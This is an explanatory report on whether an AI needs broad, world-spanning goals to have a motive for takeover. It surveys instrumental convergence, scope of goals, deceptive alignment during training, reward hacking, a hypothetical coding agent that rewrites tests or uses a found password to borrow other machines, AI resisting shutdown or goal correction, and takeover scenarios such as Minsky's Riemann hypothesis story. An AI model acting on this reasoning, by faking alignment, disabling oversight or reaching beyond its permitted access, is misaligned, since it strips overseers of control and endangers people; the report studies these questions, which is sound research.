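# World-spanning and local goals: does an AI need broad aims to have a motive for takeover?

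## What makes a goal local or world-spanning

A goal is local if fulfilling it depends only on something small, such as one codebase, one task or one sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment in which an AI system works). A goal is world-spanning if fulfilling it depends on the state of much of the world, so that more control over the world can nearly always help fulfil it. The difference matters to people who study AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity that humans cannot reverse, because arguments that takeover could happen usually start from an AI whose goals reach far beyond its immediate task.

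Much of the work that people give to AI systems is narrow, such as fixing a bug, summarising a contract or booking a flight. Researchers disagree about whether a system whose only goal was to complete such a task could still have a motive to control the wider world. Part of the disagreement is substantive, and part arises because writers use the same words, especially "scope", to mean different things.

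### Goals, power and takeover

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a trained system as planning towards goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This report uses "goal" to mean an outcome that a system consistently selects its actions to bring about, based on its own predictions. A system can have a goal in this sense without feelings or consciousness, and "wants" and "cares about" are used here as shorthand for having one.

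A system's goal may differ from the job its developers meant to give it. Ngo and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grab a ball with a claw. The AI instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the human judges, so they rewarded it. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

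A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps it reach another goal. A robot sent for coffee may "want" the lift to work, but only because that helps it fetch the coffee. "Local" and "world-spanning" describe final goals. An instrumental goal can be far larger than the final goal it serves, and most of the dispute is about when that happens.

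Power means resources (such as money and computing capacity), access and influence that help with a wide range of goals. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes this power *to* do things from power *over* people. An AI could acquire a good deal of the first kind without making anyone worse off. It could want power over people as a means to its goals, since people can do useful work for it and can also get in its way, for instance by shutting it down.

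Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", a phrase that often appears beside it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people can lose control of the things they care about through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. That can happen without a motive, but an AI needs one to *seek* takeover, at least as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the phrase in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. In his usage, the AI must choose its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about takeover.

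What connects ordinary goals to power is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put forward: some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal. It is easy to get more out of this thesis than it contains. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart three claims that often travel together:

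- power would help many agents to reach their goals;
- many agents will therefore pursue power;
- they will pursue it to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Even an agent without such scruples might need only a little power.

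The mathematical versions of the thesis leave a similar gap. Ngo and colleagues summarise a theorem by Alexander Turner and co-authors, who define the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions (rules that assign a score to each situation). The theorem shows that the best strategies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power states. Because this is a tendency across many goals, it does not settle what the best strategy is for one particular goal, such as getting a set of software tests to pass. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis has a core of truth, but warns that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis does not predict what the agent will do.

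### Four meanings of scope

The scope of a goal is how much of the world, in space, time and kinds of situation, makes a difference to how well the goal is met. Ngo and colleagues call a goal "broadly scoped" if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. A goal can therefore be broad in one of these four respects and narrow in the rest, so it helps to consider them separately.

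Whether a goal is local depends partly on where its outcome lies. Chin and colleagues treat a goal as a set of desired states of the world. In those terms, a goal is local in place if someone could tell whether the world was in that set by inspecting one small thing, such as a single repository.

**Time.** Goals differ in how far into the future the outcome matters. Bales contrasts two goals for a stock-trading system. One is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The other is to make money, where more is always better and there is no limit on when or how.

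A goal is broader if the system applies it in more kinds of situation. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned something closer to "follow instructions" than to "follow instructions in English". They also count a goal as broader if the system still pursues it in unusual situations, such as those where it has only a small chance of affecting the outcome.

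A goal is **satiable** if limited resources can fully or almost fully meet it, so that more resources add little. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger, which matters a great deal to a starving person but very little once they have eaten. An AI that only wanted a grading program to give its work a high score would likewise need few resources to be satisfied. But if an AI has even one open-ended goal, its goals as a whole are not satiable. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who needs only so much oxygen but would always like to improve the world further.

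A few invented goals show how freely the four combine.

| Goal | Place | Time | Kinds of situation | Do limited resources suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep this one server running for ever | One machine | No end | Anything that could affect the machine | Never quite |
| Push world wheat prices as low as possible by tomorrow | The whole world | One day | One market | No |
| Correct the spelling of whatever text a user pastes in | One text at a time | Seconds | Any text in any language | Yes |
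| Keep the world free of smallpox this year | The whole world | One year | One disease | Almost |
| Be as sure as possible that this cauldron is full at 1 p.m. | One cauldron | Until 1 p.m. | Anything that could affect the cauldron | No |

The server goal is local but long-lived, while the wheat goal is broad but ends within two days. The smallpox goal covers every person on Earth but hardly counts as world-spanning in the full sense, because the disease is already gone and more control over the world would do little more to keep it away.

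*Task goal*, an entry written for Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, uses a story about a cauldron to show how a goal can look bounded without being so. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick assigns a value of 1 to every future in which the cauldron is full at one o'clock and 0 to every other future, and picks whatever action has the highest expected value. The expected value of an action is then the probability that the cauldron ends up full. That probability never reaches 1, because the broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupt. If one more bucket raises it from 0.9990 to 0.9991, the bucket is worth pouring, because nothing else in the goal counts against pouring it. The goal is limited in space and time, and its value cannot exceed 1, but the broomstick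 always has a reason to put in more effort. *Task goal* therefore reserves the word "task" for goals that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort.

### What a goal is about, and where its means lie

None of the four meanings depends on where the best means to a goal are. A goal can be about something local even when the most effective way to achieve it involves places that aren't part of the goal.

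The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. He argues that such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. He later shortened this to "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

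Russell explained the logic in an online exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy world, the agent's only reward comes from delivering the coffee. A human switches the agent off along the way with some probability *p*, unless the agent first presses a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button raises the probability that the coffee arrives from 1 − *p* to 1. The best strategy therefore includes pressing it for any *p* above zero, even though the reward contains nothing about humans, survival or power. This follows mathematically, but the example assumes that the button is within reach, that pressing it carries no penalty, and that the agent cares about nothing except coffee. It is unclear how often a real situation has all of those features.

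The same reasoning works for local goals in general. Write *x* for the state of the thing that the goal is about and *y* for the state of everything else. A local goal assigns a value *u*(*x*) that ignores *y*. The agent, however, ranks each action *a* by its expected value:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*x* | *a*) · *u*(*x*), summed over the possible states *x*.

The rest of the world, *y*, does not appear in *u*, but it still influences P(*x* | *a*) because *y* often affects *x*. An agent can therefore have strong reasons to interfere with the rest of the world even if it cares only about *x*. Spillover is action on the wider world for the sake of a local goal.

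A deadline on an AI's final goal is also a deadline on every instrumental goal beneath it, because means have to come before the end they serve. Ngo and colleagues observe that survival is useful to the coffee robot only until it has fetched the coffee. Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, makes the same point about larger gains. An AI that must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time. Limiting a goal to one place doesn't limit its instrumental goals in this way. Even with a deadline, though, any damage the AI does can last long after its motive has ended.

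*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates a system's goal-directedness from its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A sandbox narrows a system's affordances but doesn't change its goals. A system with a world-spanning goal may therefore be in a sandbox where it can't act on that goal, and a system with a purely local goal may have internet access and a company credit card.

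### Two coding agents

The discussion from here on uses two examples. The first is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. Its only final goal is for the tests in one repository (a project's store of code) to pass. The tests are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The second is an agent whose goal is for all the world's software to be free of bugs.

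The bug-hating agent clearly has a world-spanning goal. Every computer on Earth matters to it, people write new code every day, and more control over programmers, companies and chips would nearly always help it reduce bugs.

The test-passing agent is harder to classify, because the description of its goal specifies only where the goal applies. It doesn't specify whether the tests must pass ten minutes from now or at every moment for as long as the repository exists, or whether the goal still applies if the owners abandon the project. It also leaves open whether the agent is done once it sees every test pass, or will keep working to reduce the small remaining doubt, like the broomstick. Agents that differ on these points could all truthfully claim the same local goal, but they would have very different uses for power.

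The goal also doesn't determine the method. With the same final goal, the agent could repair the code, as its owners hope. It could instead rewrite the tests so that they pass whatever the code does, which is reward hacking but stays inside the repository. If the tests kept running out of time, it could use a password it had come across to borrow another team's machines, which would be spillover. In the most extreme case, it could make sure that no human could ever cancel the job.

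There are three main views about whether a capable AI given a local task would have a motive for takeover. The first is that such a motive requires broad goals, and that advanced AI is likely to acquire them even if people train it on narrow work. The second is that a local goal is enough. Even if an agent cared only about its work in one code repository, control over the wider world would make success there at least slightly more certain. The third is that an agent whose goals really are local has no motive for takeover, and that such agents can do most of the work people want from AI.

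## The view that takeover motives need broad goals, and that such goals are likely

The coffee robot has a reason to survive only until it delivers the coffee. On the first view, an AI needs a broader goal than this to have a motive for taking over the world, and training is likely to give it one whether or not developers want it to. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann base their version of this argument on how companies train AI. They accept that a narrow goal can give rise to instrumental goals, but they focus on the much larger ones that a broad goal would produce.

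Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as writing software or running a company. They assume that developers first train a neural network to predict large amounts of text and other data, then train it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. The scores reflect human judgements of the network's work on many kinds of computer task.

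### From training to takeover

The first step in the argument is that trained systems will have goals, meaning outcomes they plan towards. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with PlaNet, an agent that considers many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and adjusts its plan. Most large networks have no separate components for these tasks, but they might learn to do them anyway. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which something like planning emerged in networks without a built-in planner. They leave open how much existing systems plan in this way, but they expect more planning over time because it makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks.

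They then give several reasons to think that some of these goals will be broadly scoped. From that point on, they assume that AGI will learn at least some such goals.

A broad goal might still be a good one, so the argument also claims that some broad goals will be misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what people want. Ngo and colleagues reason that training favours goals that consistently correlate with reward. If human judges regularly reward convincing falsehoods, a system may learn to value being convincing. It may also learn to value the recorded score itself, or something that helps with many tasks, such as acquiring resources. In that last case, the AI would want a form of power for its own sake, without first having to reason that power would serve some other goal.

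A system could learn good goals alongside bad ones, but Ngo and colleagues doubt that the good ones would be enough. They imagine a system that values both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can invent a great many ways to make money, it will probably find some that it considers honest and we don't.

The last step in the argument is that an AI with broad goals would seek power. Money, allies and protection against being modified help with most goals, and such an AI could use them on a large scale for a long time. Many kinds of power are zero-sum, and people would use theirs to correct or switch off a misaligned AI. Ngo and colleagues conclude that a misaligned AI with broad goals would have a reason to disempower humanity. They sketch two ways this could happen. AI assistants could take on more and more responsibility until they effectively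 control large organisations, or AI could design new weapons and get hold of the means to make them.

If the goals were narrow, the other steps could still produce a system that misbehaves, like the AI that held its claw in front of the camera. But such a system would have no reason to seek power on a large scale.

### Reasons to expect broad goals

The main reason to think broad goals are likely is generalisation, which is how a system applies its training to new situations. Ngo and colleagues expect capable networks to learn abstract concepts that carry over to new situations, along with goals built from those concepts. Their chief example is InstructGPT, which was trained mostly on English instructions but also follows instructions in French. A more advanced system might similarly learn to follow instructions that take longer, call for different strategies or are more ambitious than any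 in its training. They add that networks trained on algorithmic problems can often solve longer versions than those in their training.

They also draw an analogy with humans, who evolved to seek the approval of those around them and grow up doing so. When they get the chance, humans often seek approval from far more people, across the world or even in later generations, using methods their ancestors never had, such as social media.

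Only in the human case does a goal clearly expand in both space and time. That case shows that learning in small groups can produce worldwide ambitions, but it is little guide to how often this would happen in AI, and many people are content with the approval of family and colleagues. The InstructGPT result is firmer evidence, but only that the model applied its goal to more kinds of situation. Each instruction still concerned a single request. A spelling corrector could work in every language and still have no use for power over any country. The algorithmic problems measure how many steps a network can carry out, not what goals it has.

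Suppose developers train the test-passing agent on ten thousand repositories. Its goal probably won't mention any of them by name, so we should expect it to carry over to the next one. But it could do so in at least two forms:

- make the tests pass in whatever repository I'm working on;
- make tests pass wherever there are tests.

The first is still local and the second spans the world. Both could fit everything the agent did in training.

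Ngo and colleagues argue that training may favour goals that a network can represent simply, and that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". The argument is persuasive for arbitrary cut-offs like this one, which a network would have no other reason to represent. It is less persuasive for the test-passing agent, which must keep track of the repository it is working on to do its job, but never needs the idea of all the tests in the world. The local form of its goal could therefore easily be simpler than the broad one.

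Restrictions could also survive because a system pursues different goals in different contexts. *AI Goals Forecast*, by the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2025), gives the example of a company that maximises profit unless there is an obvious disaster nearby and people are begging it for help. The company doesn't donate to disaster relief elsewhere or prepare for future disasters, because its second goal stays dormant until the right situation comes up. Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that arrangements like this would feature prominently in the goals of a hypothetical future AI. However, an AI with such an arrangement might be content with its repository on most days and still pursue a broader goal in an unusual situation.

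#### Training on long and ambitious work

Broad goals could also arise without surprising generalisation, because developers may train AI directly on work that takes a long time or allows many strategies. Ngo and colleagues mention scientific research and running large organisations. They recognise that a half-trained system learning by trial and error in a real company could do a lot of damage, but think developers might avoid this by using records of human behaviour or giving broad instructions in ordinary language.

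Carlsmith is more doubtful about the commercial pressure. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he agrees that some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio, probably require AI that cares about fairly distant outcomes. But he sees no strong argument that companies would profit from AI whose goals have no time limit, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. He also notes that an unlimited horizon could arise by accident. For example, developers who train an AI to be harmless might produce one that also wants to minimise harm in the distant future.

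The argument doesn't need a goal with no time limit, though, because five years might be plenty of time for a very capable AI to gain power and use it. Ngo and colleagues point out that even a copy of an AI that runs only briefly could plan beyond its own run, perhaps by starting new copies that share its goal.

Kokotajlo imagines an AI that can work on its own for weeks, although nearly all its training consists of much shorter tasks. If that is right, developers may get systems that can work for long periods without training them on long projects. But these systems may not have long-range goals, since an agent that can work on a repository for three weeks may still have no goals beyond that repository.

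In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that an AI capable of projects on the scale of curing cancer must choose its actions largely for their consequences. They reason that nobody can list the necessary steps in advance, so people have to specify the outcome and leave the AI to reach it despite obstacles that no one foresaw.

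They then consider the objection that an AI might want only to solve one problem. They answer that a trained AI's goals will probably have many components, and that developers can't control training finely enough to keep every component in the range that is "safely bounded but still able to do hard tasks". As a made-up example, if an AI's goals have ten components, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being bounded, the chance that all ten are bounded is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With twenty components, it falls to about 12 percent.

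The same training process produces all the components, so they are unlikely to be independent, and the real figure could be higher. The threat also depends on what the unbounded component is about. An endless desire for tidier code comments is a less obvious threat than an endless desire for knowledge, one of the goals Barnett and Gillen worry about. They also limit their claim to very hard tasks, and say that AI that writes relatively simple code can easily be both useful and safe.

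#### How deception could favour broad goals

Once an AI has a broad and misaligned goal, training might preserve it. Suppose the AI understands that it is in training and has a goal its developers would not reward. Acting on the goal now would get it a little of what it wants, but training would then change its goals. If it behaves as the developers wish instead, it may keep the goal and act on it after release.

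Suppose that acting on its goal is worth 1 to an AI in each period. If the AI acts during training, it gets 1 and then nothing, because training corrects it. If it waits, it gets 0 now and 1 in each of, say, 100 periods after release. An AI that cares only about the present period will act, since 1 is more than 0, while an AI that cares about the whole future will wait, since 100 is more than 1. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when an AI behaves well in training mainly as a means to some later end. Ngo and colleagues suggest that AIs with broad misaligned goals could therefore keep getting high reward where AIs with narrower versions of the same goals would not.

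This would work only against narrow goals that conflict with the reward. The test-passing agent's goal already matches what its developers reward, at least while it repairs the code honestly, so training would not select against that goal, however narrow it is. The AI would also need to have the broad goal already, along with an understanding of training good enough to act on. Deception might then explain why a broad goal lasts, but not how it arose.

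Ngo and colleagues mention one further route. A system that interacts with the real world can have larger effects than its developers intended, and these can feed back into its training. For example, a predictive model may learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. In an older experiment, an evolutionary algorithm designed an oscillator (a circuit that produces a repeating signal) that used radio signals from nearby computers. In both cases the system reaches outside its intended boundaries, but neither case requires a broad goal. The circuit used the computers' signals without having any aim concerning the computers.

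### Where other arguments put scope

Not every version of the argument for AI takeover mentions how broad an AI's goals must be. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. In simplified form, they state that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would enable them to do.
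2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with serious results, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
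6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 percent in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. According to the third and fourth premises, the power-seeking results from problems with the systems' objectives, but neither premise specifies how broad those objectives must be.

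One premise of Ngo's earlier series *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) is that AGIs will pursue long-term, large-scale goals, partly because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and partly because the resulting goals will "sometimes" generalise to a larger scope. Even if this happens only sometimes, that may be enough for concern if people build many such systems and a single one could do great harm.

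The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use "open-ended" for goals with no limits in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, and "closed-ended" for goals such as having fun tonight. They introduce the distinction when answering an objection, and their main argument doesn't explicitly depend on it.

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power in the way that people fear. The agency conditions are that it can make plans, that these plans drive its behaviour, that it sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and that it considers plans for seizing power. The motivation conditions are that it cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and that it cares about outcomes far enough ahead to give it time to both gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to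 produce agents that meet these conditions or come close. He does not require that the outcomes be spread over a large part of the world.

| Argument | Does it name scope? | Definition | What would make that part false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI safety from first principles* | Yes, within a premise | Long-term and large-scale goals | Trained goals stay as small as the training tasks |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | No | None | Developers can easily build useful planners whose goals never favour unintended power-seeking |
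| Ngo and colleagues | Yes, first argued for and then assumed | Long timeframes, large scales, many tasks or new situations | Trained goals stay within the timeframes, scales and situations of training |
| Barnett and Gillen | Yes, as "ambitiousness", in reply to an objection | Ambitious, long-term goals, as opposed to ones that a single success satisfies | Developers can keep every part of an AI's goals bounded and still get hard science from it |
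| Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung | Yes, in reply to an objection | No limits in time or space | AGI has only closed-ended goals |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | Only in time | Long enough to gain power and use it | The AI cares only about outcomes that come too soon |

### Whether leaving scope out hides a gap

Carlsmith's six-premise argument is valid even though it doesn't mention the scope of an AI's goals. His third premise is about systems that would seek power in unintended ways, so an AI with a mistaken but harmless small goal doesn't count. But scope affects how probable the premise is. Anyone who thinks developers can easily build useful planners with small goals should give it a low probability. Because the wording doesn't mention scope, a reader could easily think of all the ways training can go wrong and forget that many of them produce an AI with no interest in power.

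Arguments that go straight from "misaligned" to "power-seeking" have a larger gap, because they rely partly on an unstated assumption that the AI's goals are broad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that disempowering humanity would help with a wide range of goals, so an AI that could easily do it would have a strong reason to. They then consider Sharadin's objection that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power. This resembles the gap that Thorstad found between wanting some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does seem better for many open-ended goals, and that developers have strong incentives to build AI with such goals.

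That reply doesn't apply to the AI that only wants to have fun tonight. But their second reply doesn't depend on broad goals. They argue that even a slight reduction in the chance of being destroyed or having its goals changed could be valuable to an AI, and need not require it to give up much if it is far more capable than humans.

Broad goals alone aren't enough to cause conflict either. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both goals cover the whole universe, yet both people could be happy with a universe of red cubes. They come into conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects, because their goals are "resource-sensitive", meaning that more resources make a difference to how well they are met.

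"Ambition" is closer than "scope" to what the argument needs, if it means how much an AI values the power it would gain, as in Carlsmith's 2025 essay. A broad goal will often make an AI more ambitious in this sense, but an AI can have one without the other, as in the smallpox example.

The terminology makes it even harder to tell whether takeover requires broad goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses "long-term" and "broadly-scoped" together to describe the objectives that a deceptive AI might hide, although a goal can be broad in ways other than duration. Ngo and colleagues also count a goal as broader if the AI keeps pursuing it when almost certain of success. They take this from an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects more intelligent agents to maximise expected value more consistently, and therefore to make ever larger plans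 for ever smaller gains in the probability of success.

By that standard the enchanted broomstick has a broadly scoped goal, even though its goal concerns only one cauldron. If any local goal that an AI pursues so relentlessly counts as broad, the claim that takeover needs broad goals is close to true by definition. If "broad" means that the goal itself concerns much of the world, the claim is substantive, but Carlsmith's conditions on motivation don't support it, because an AI whose only goal was to keep one server running forever would meet both of them.

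## The view that a local goal is enough

Some people think a local goal is enough to give an AI a motive for takeover, because small things depend on larger ones. Suppose an AI's only goal was to keep one server running forever. The server would need electricity, spare parts and a company willing to pay for both, and anyone with a key to the building could unplug it. The AI would therefore have some use for control over these people and resources, even though it cared only about the server.

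This argument applies even if training doesn't turn a narrow goal into a broad one. Suppose the test-passing agent wants exactly what its developers intended. Its best plan inside the repository has a 99 percent chance of success, while a plan that begins by seizing the company's data centres has a 99.9 percent chance. If the agent ranks plans only by their chance of success, it will choose to seize the data centres. It has no interest in the data centres themselves, and would drop this plan if it found a better one.

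How often an agent would face such a choice depends on what in the wider world could improve its chances of success. Several things could help a coding agent, some much more plausibly than others.

### Getting more resources

The simplest reason for an agent to reach outside the repository is that its job needs more resources than it has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace this part of instrumental convergence to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any capable AI would want to amass resources. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip-making AI, which never has enough resources because it can turn any spare matter into more paperclips.

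By contrast, if the test-passing agent has to finish in eight hours and the full set of tests takes ten to run, a second machine solves its problem. A third might help a little, but a thousandth would sit idle. For most programming jobs, an agent would stop needing more resources long before it had a country's worth of computers.

The agent's use for more resources runs out later if the tests are harder. A programmer could write a test that passes only when the code finds the prime factors of a number with a thousand digits. The goal would still concern one repository, but with publicly known methods the agent could use every computer on Earth and still need more. Deleting the test would be much easier. So a goal like this gives the agent a reason to seek resources far beyond the repository only if the task is very hard and the goal rules out cheating.

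### Making sure the job is done

An agent that has finished its job may not be certain that it has. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make a limited number of paperclips, say a million. Once it has made them, it should still assign a tiny probability to having miscounted or to its sensors being faulty. It therefore keeps counting, inspecting and making spares. It can always use better instruments, and more computers to work out what it might have missed.

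The test-passing agent could have similar doubts. The program that reports the results might contain a bug, or a bad memory chip might have turned a failure into a pass. Even if the agent is 99.9999 percent sure that the tests pass, it has the same reason to keep checking as the enchanted broomstick has to keep pouring.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the broomstick to explain this in a 2017 talk. He blamed the flood partly on the broomstick's relentless maximising and partly on what was missing from its instructions. Mickey Mouse cares about many things besides filling the cauldron, such as keeping the workshop dry and not getting anyone killed, but none of these are in the instructions.

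An agent that doubts it has met its goal, though, has reason to check only while it could still fix any problem it finds. If the goal was for the tests to pass at five o'clock and it is now six, nothing the agent does can change whether they passed. Bostrom's AI has no deadline, so it can correct a miscount later. An agent whose goal was to *know* as surely as possible whether the tests had passed at five would have a longer-lasting motive, because it could go on improving its knowledge indefinitely.

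It is also unclear how much of this checking would involve power over people. The agent could settle most of its doubts about a small repository with a second computer and a different testing program. The remaining doubts, such as whether its own reasoning is sound, could use up unlimited computing, but extra computers probably help least with those.

### Protecting the repository

People are a more direct threat to the agent's success than faulty memory chips. A developer could add a test that fails, the owner could close the project, and the company that hosts the repository could go bankrupt. If the agent wants the tests to keep passing, it has a reason to prevent all of these, and each precaution creates something else to protect. For example, a backup server needs electricity that someone has to pay for.

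How much the agent gains from control over the main threats to the repository depends heavily on how long its goal lasts. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that something will ruin the repository, and that this control would reduce it to 0.01 percent. If the tests have to keep passing for a century, control raises the chance of success from about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) to about 99 percent. If they only have to keep passing for the next ten minutes, it raises the chance by about one in five million, even if the agent could get control instantly.

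Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* lists an AI that only wants to keep a single button pressed alongside AIs that want to make as many paperclips or diamonds as possible, and suggests that such different agents might share some of their best strategies. This is plausible if the button has to stay pressed forever, since anything that might one day move it would be a threat, but much less plausible if it only has to stay pressed for a few hours.

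The agent might also want to protect itself because, like the coffee robot, it can't finish the job if someone switches it off. It has a reason to keep its goal too, because a version that no longer cared about the tests would be less likely to make them pass. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a case in which the developers have made a mistake in specifying the goal and want to correct it. The AI would then have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them to prevent the correction.

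However, a coding agent can often best avoid being switched off by doing its work well. Its owners also want the tests to pass, and they have little reason to interrupt an agent that is making progress. The conflict is sharper when the agent is doing something its owners would object to, such as rewriting the tests, or when they want to cancel the project.

### Removing rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about an AI completely indifferent to humanity, Soares gives a further reason for an AI to act against people. People who have just built one superintelligent AI could build another, and the second might be a serious opponent even if humanity wasn't. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first AI to get rid of people than to protect everything it builds from whatever they might create next.

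Soares's main argument in the essay is that living things contain a lot of energy, which an indifferent AI could use. He considers the objection that there is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, and answers that the AI would take the energy on Earth as well, so long as it was worth more than the effort of collecting it. He applies this argument only to an AI that could achieve its goals better with more resources. That condition is easy to meet for an AI that wants paperclips, but much harder for one that wants a few hundred tests to pass.

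The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have put numbers on what an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month, and a powerful AI could use a tiny share of its resources to keep people from ever seriously inconveniencing it. Sparing people would require so little that even a very slight preference for leaving them alive would be enough to save them. Christiano still thought that a takeover had roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. The reasons he found most convincing were that AIs might be at war with each other, or might be too weak to secure control in a gentler way.

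Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He also said the essay was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all.

This disagreement is mostly about what an AI would do to people after a takeover. An AI could prevent rivals without killing anyone by controlling who owns advanced chips, and that would still count as a takeover if people could never reverse it. Another participant in the discussion said that an AI civilisation would have the resources to provide several superintelligent police officers for every human being.

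A future superintelligence is a problem for the test-passing agent only if it might interfere with the repository before the job is over, and nobody will build one in the next ten minutes. The agent's likely rivals are other programs waiting to use the same machines, and it could deal with them by changing its place in the queue.

### Small tasks that need new science

Some tasks are larger than their short descriptions suggest. Yudkowsky's example is to put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level on a plate, and then do nothing else. The result would be small, but nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell. The AI would first have to invent the technology, which might require laboratories, experiments and a lot of new biology.

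The earlier reasons for an agent to reach beyond its local goal all depended partly on how relentlessly, or for how long, it pursued that goal. But Yudkowsky's strawberry task would require capabilities that nobody has today, even for an AI that would stop at a 95 percent chance of success. He uses the example to ask whether people could get an AI powerful enough to do the task without it also doing something catastrophic.

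Benson-Tilsen and Soares give curing cancer as an example of a more useful task with the same difficulty. An AI told to do this might kidnap human subjects for experiments, or cover the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Curing cancer isn't a local goal, since it concerns patients everywhere, but an AI told to cure one patient of a cancer with no known cure might need much of the same research.

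An AI could need a lot of science without needing to take over. Human biologists also need laboratories and volunteers, and they get them by applying for grants and asking for consent. An AI could do the same if it had enough time and people thought the project was worthwhile. The example shows that a small goal can require great capability. Whether the AI would use that capability against people depends on whether force or deception would produce the strawberries more reliably than cooperation.

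### The machine that wanted to settle a conjecture

In the best-known story about a small goal that leads an AI to consume the world, the AI has a very hard task and wants to be certain of the result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute the story to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the version on the forum LessWrong, the AI converts the whole solar system into "computronium", or matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity in the process.

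The goal is very small in scope. It concerns a single mathematical statement, and a proof would fit on a hard drive. Minsky chose a problem that had been unsolved since 1859, so a machine could plausibly need extraordinary resources to solve it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

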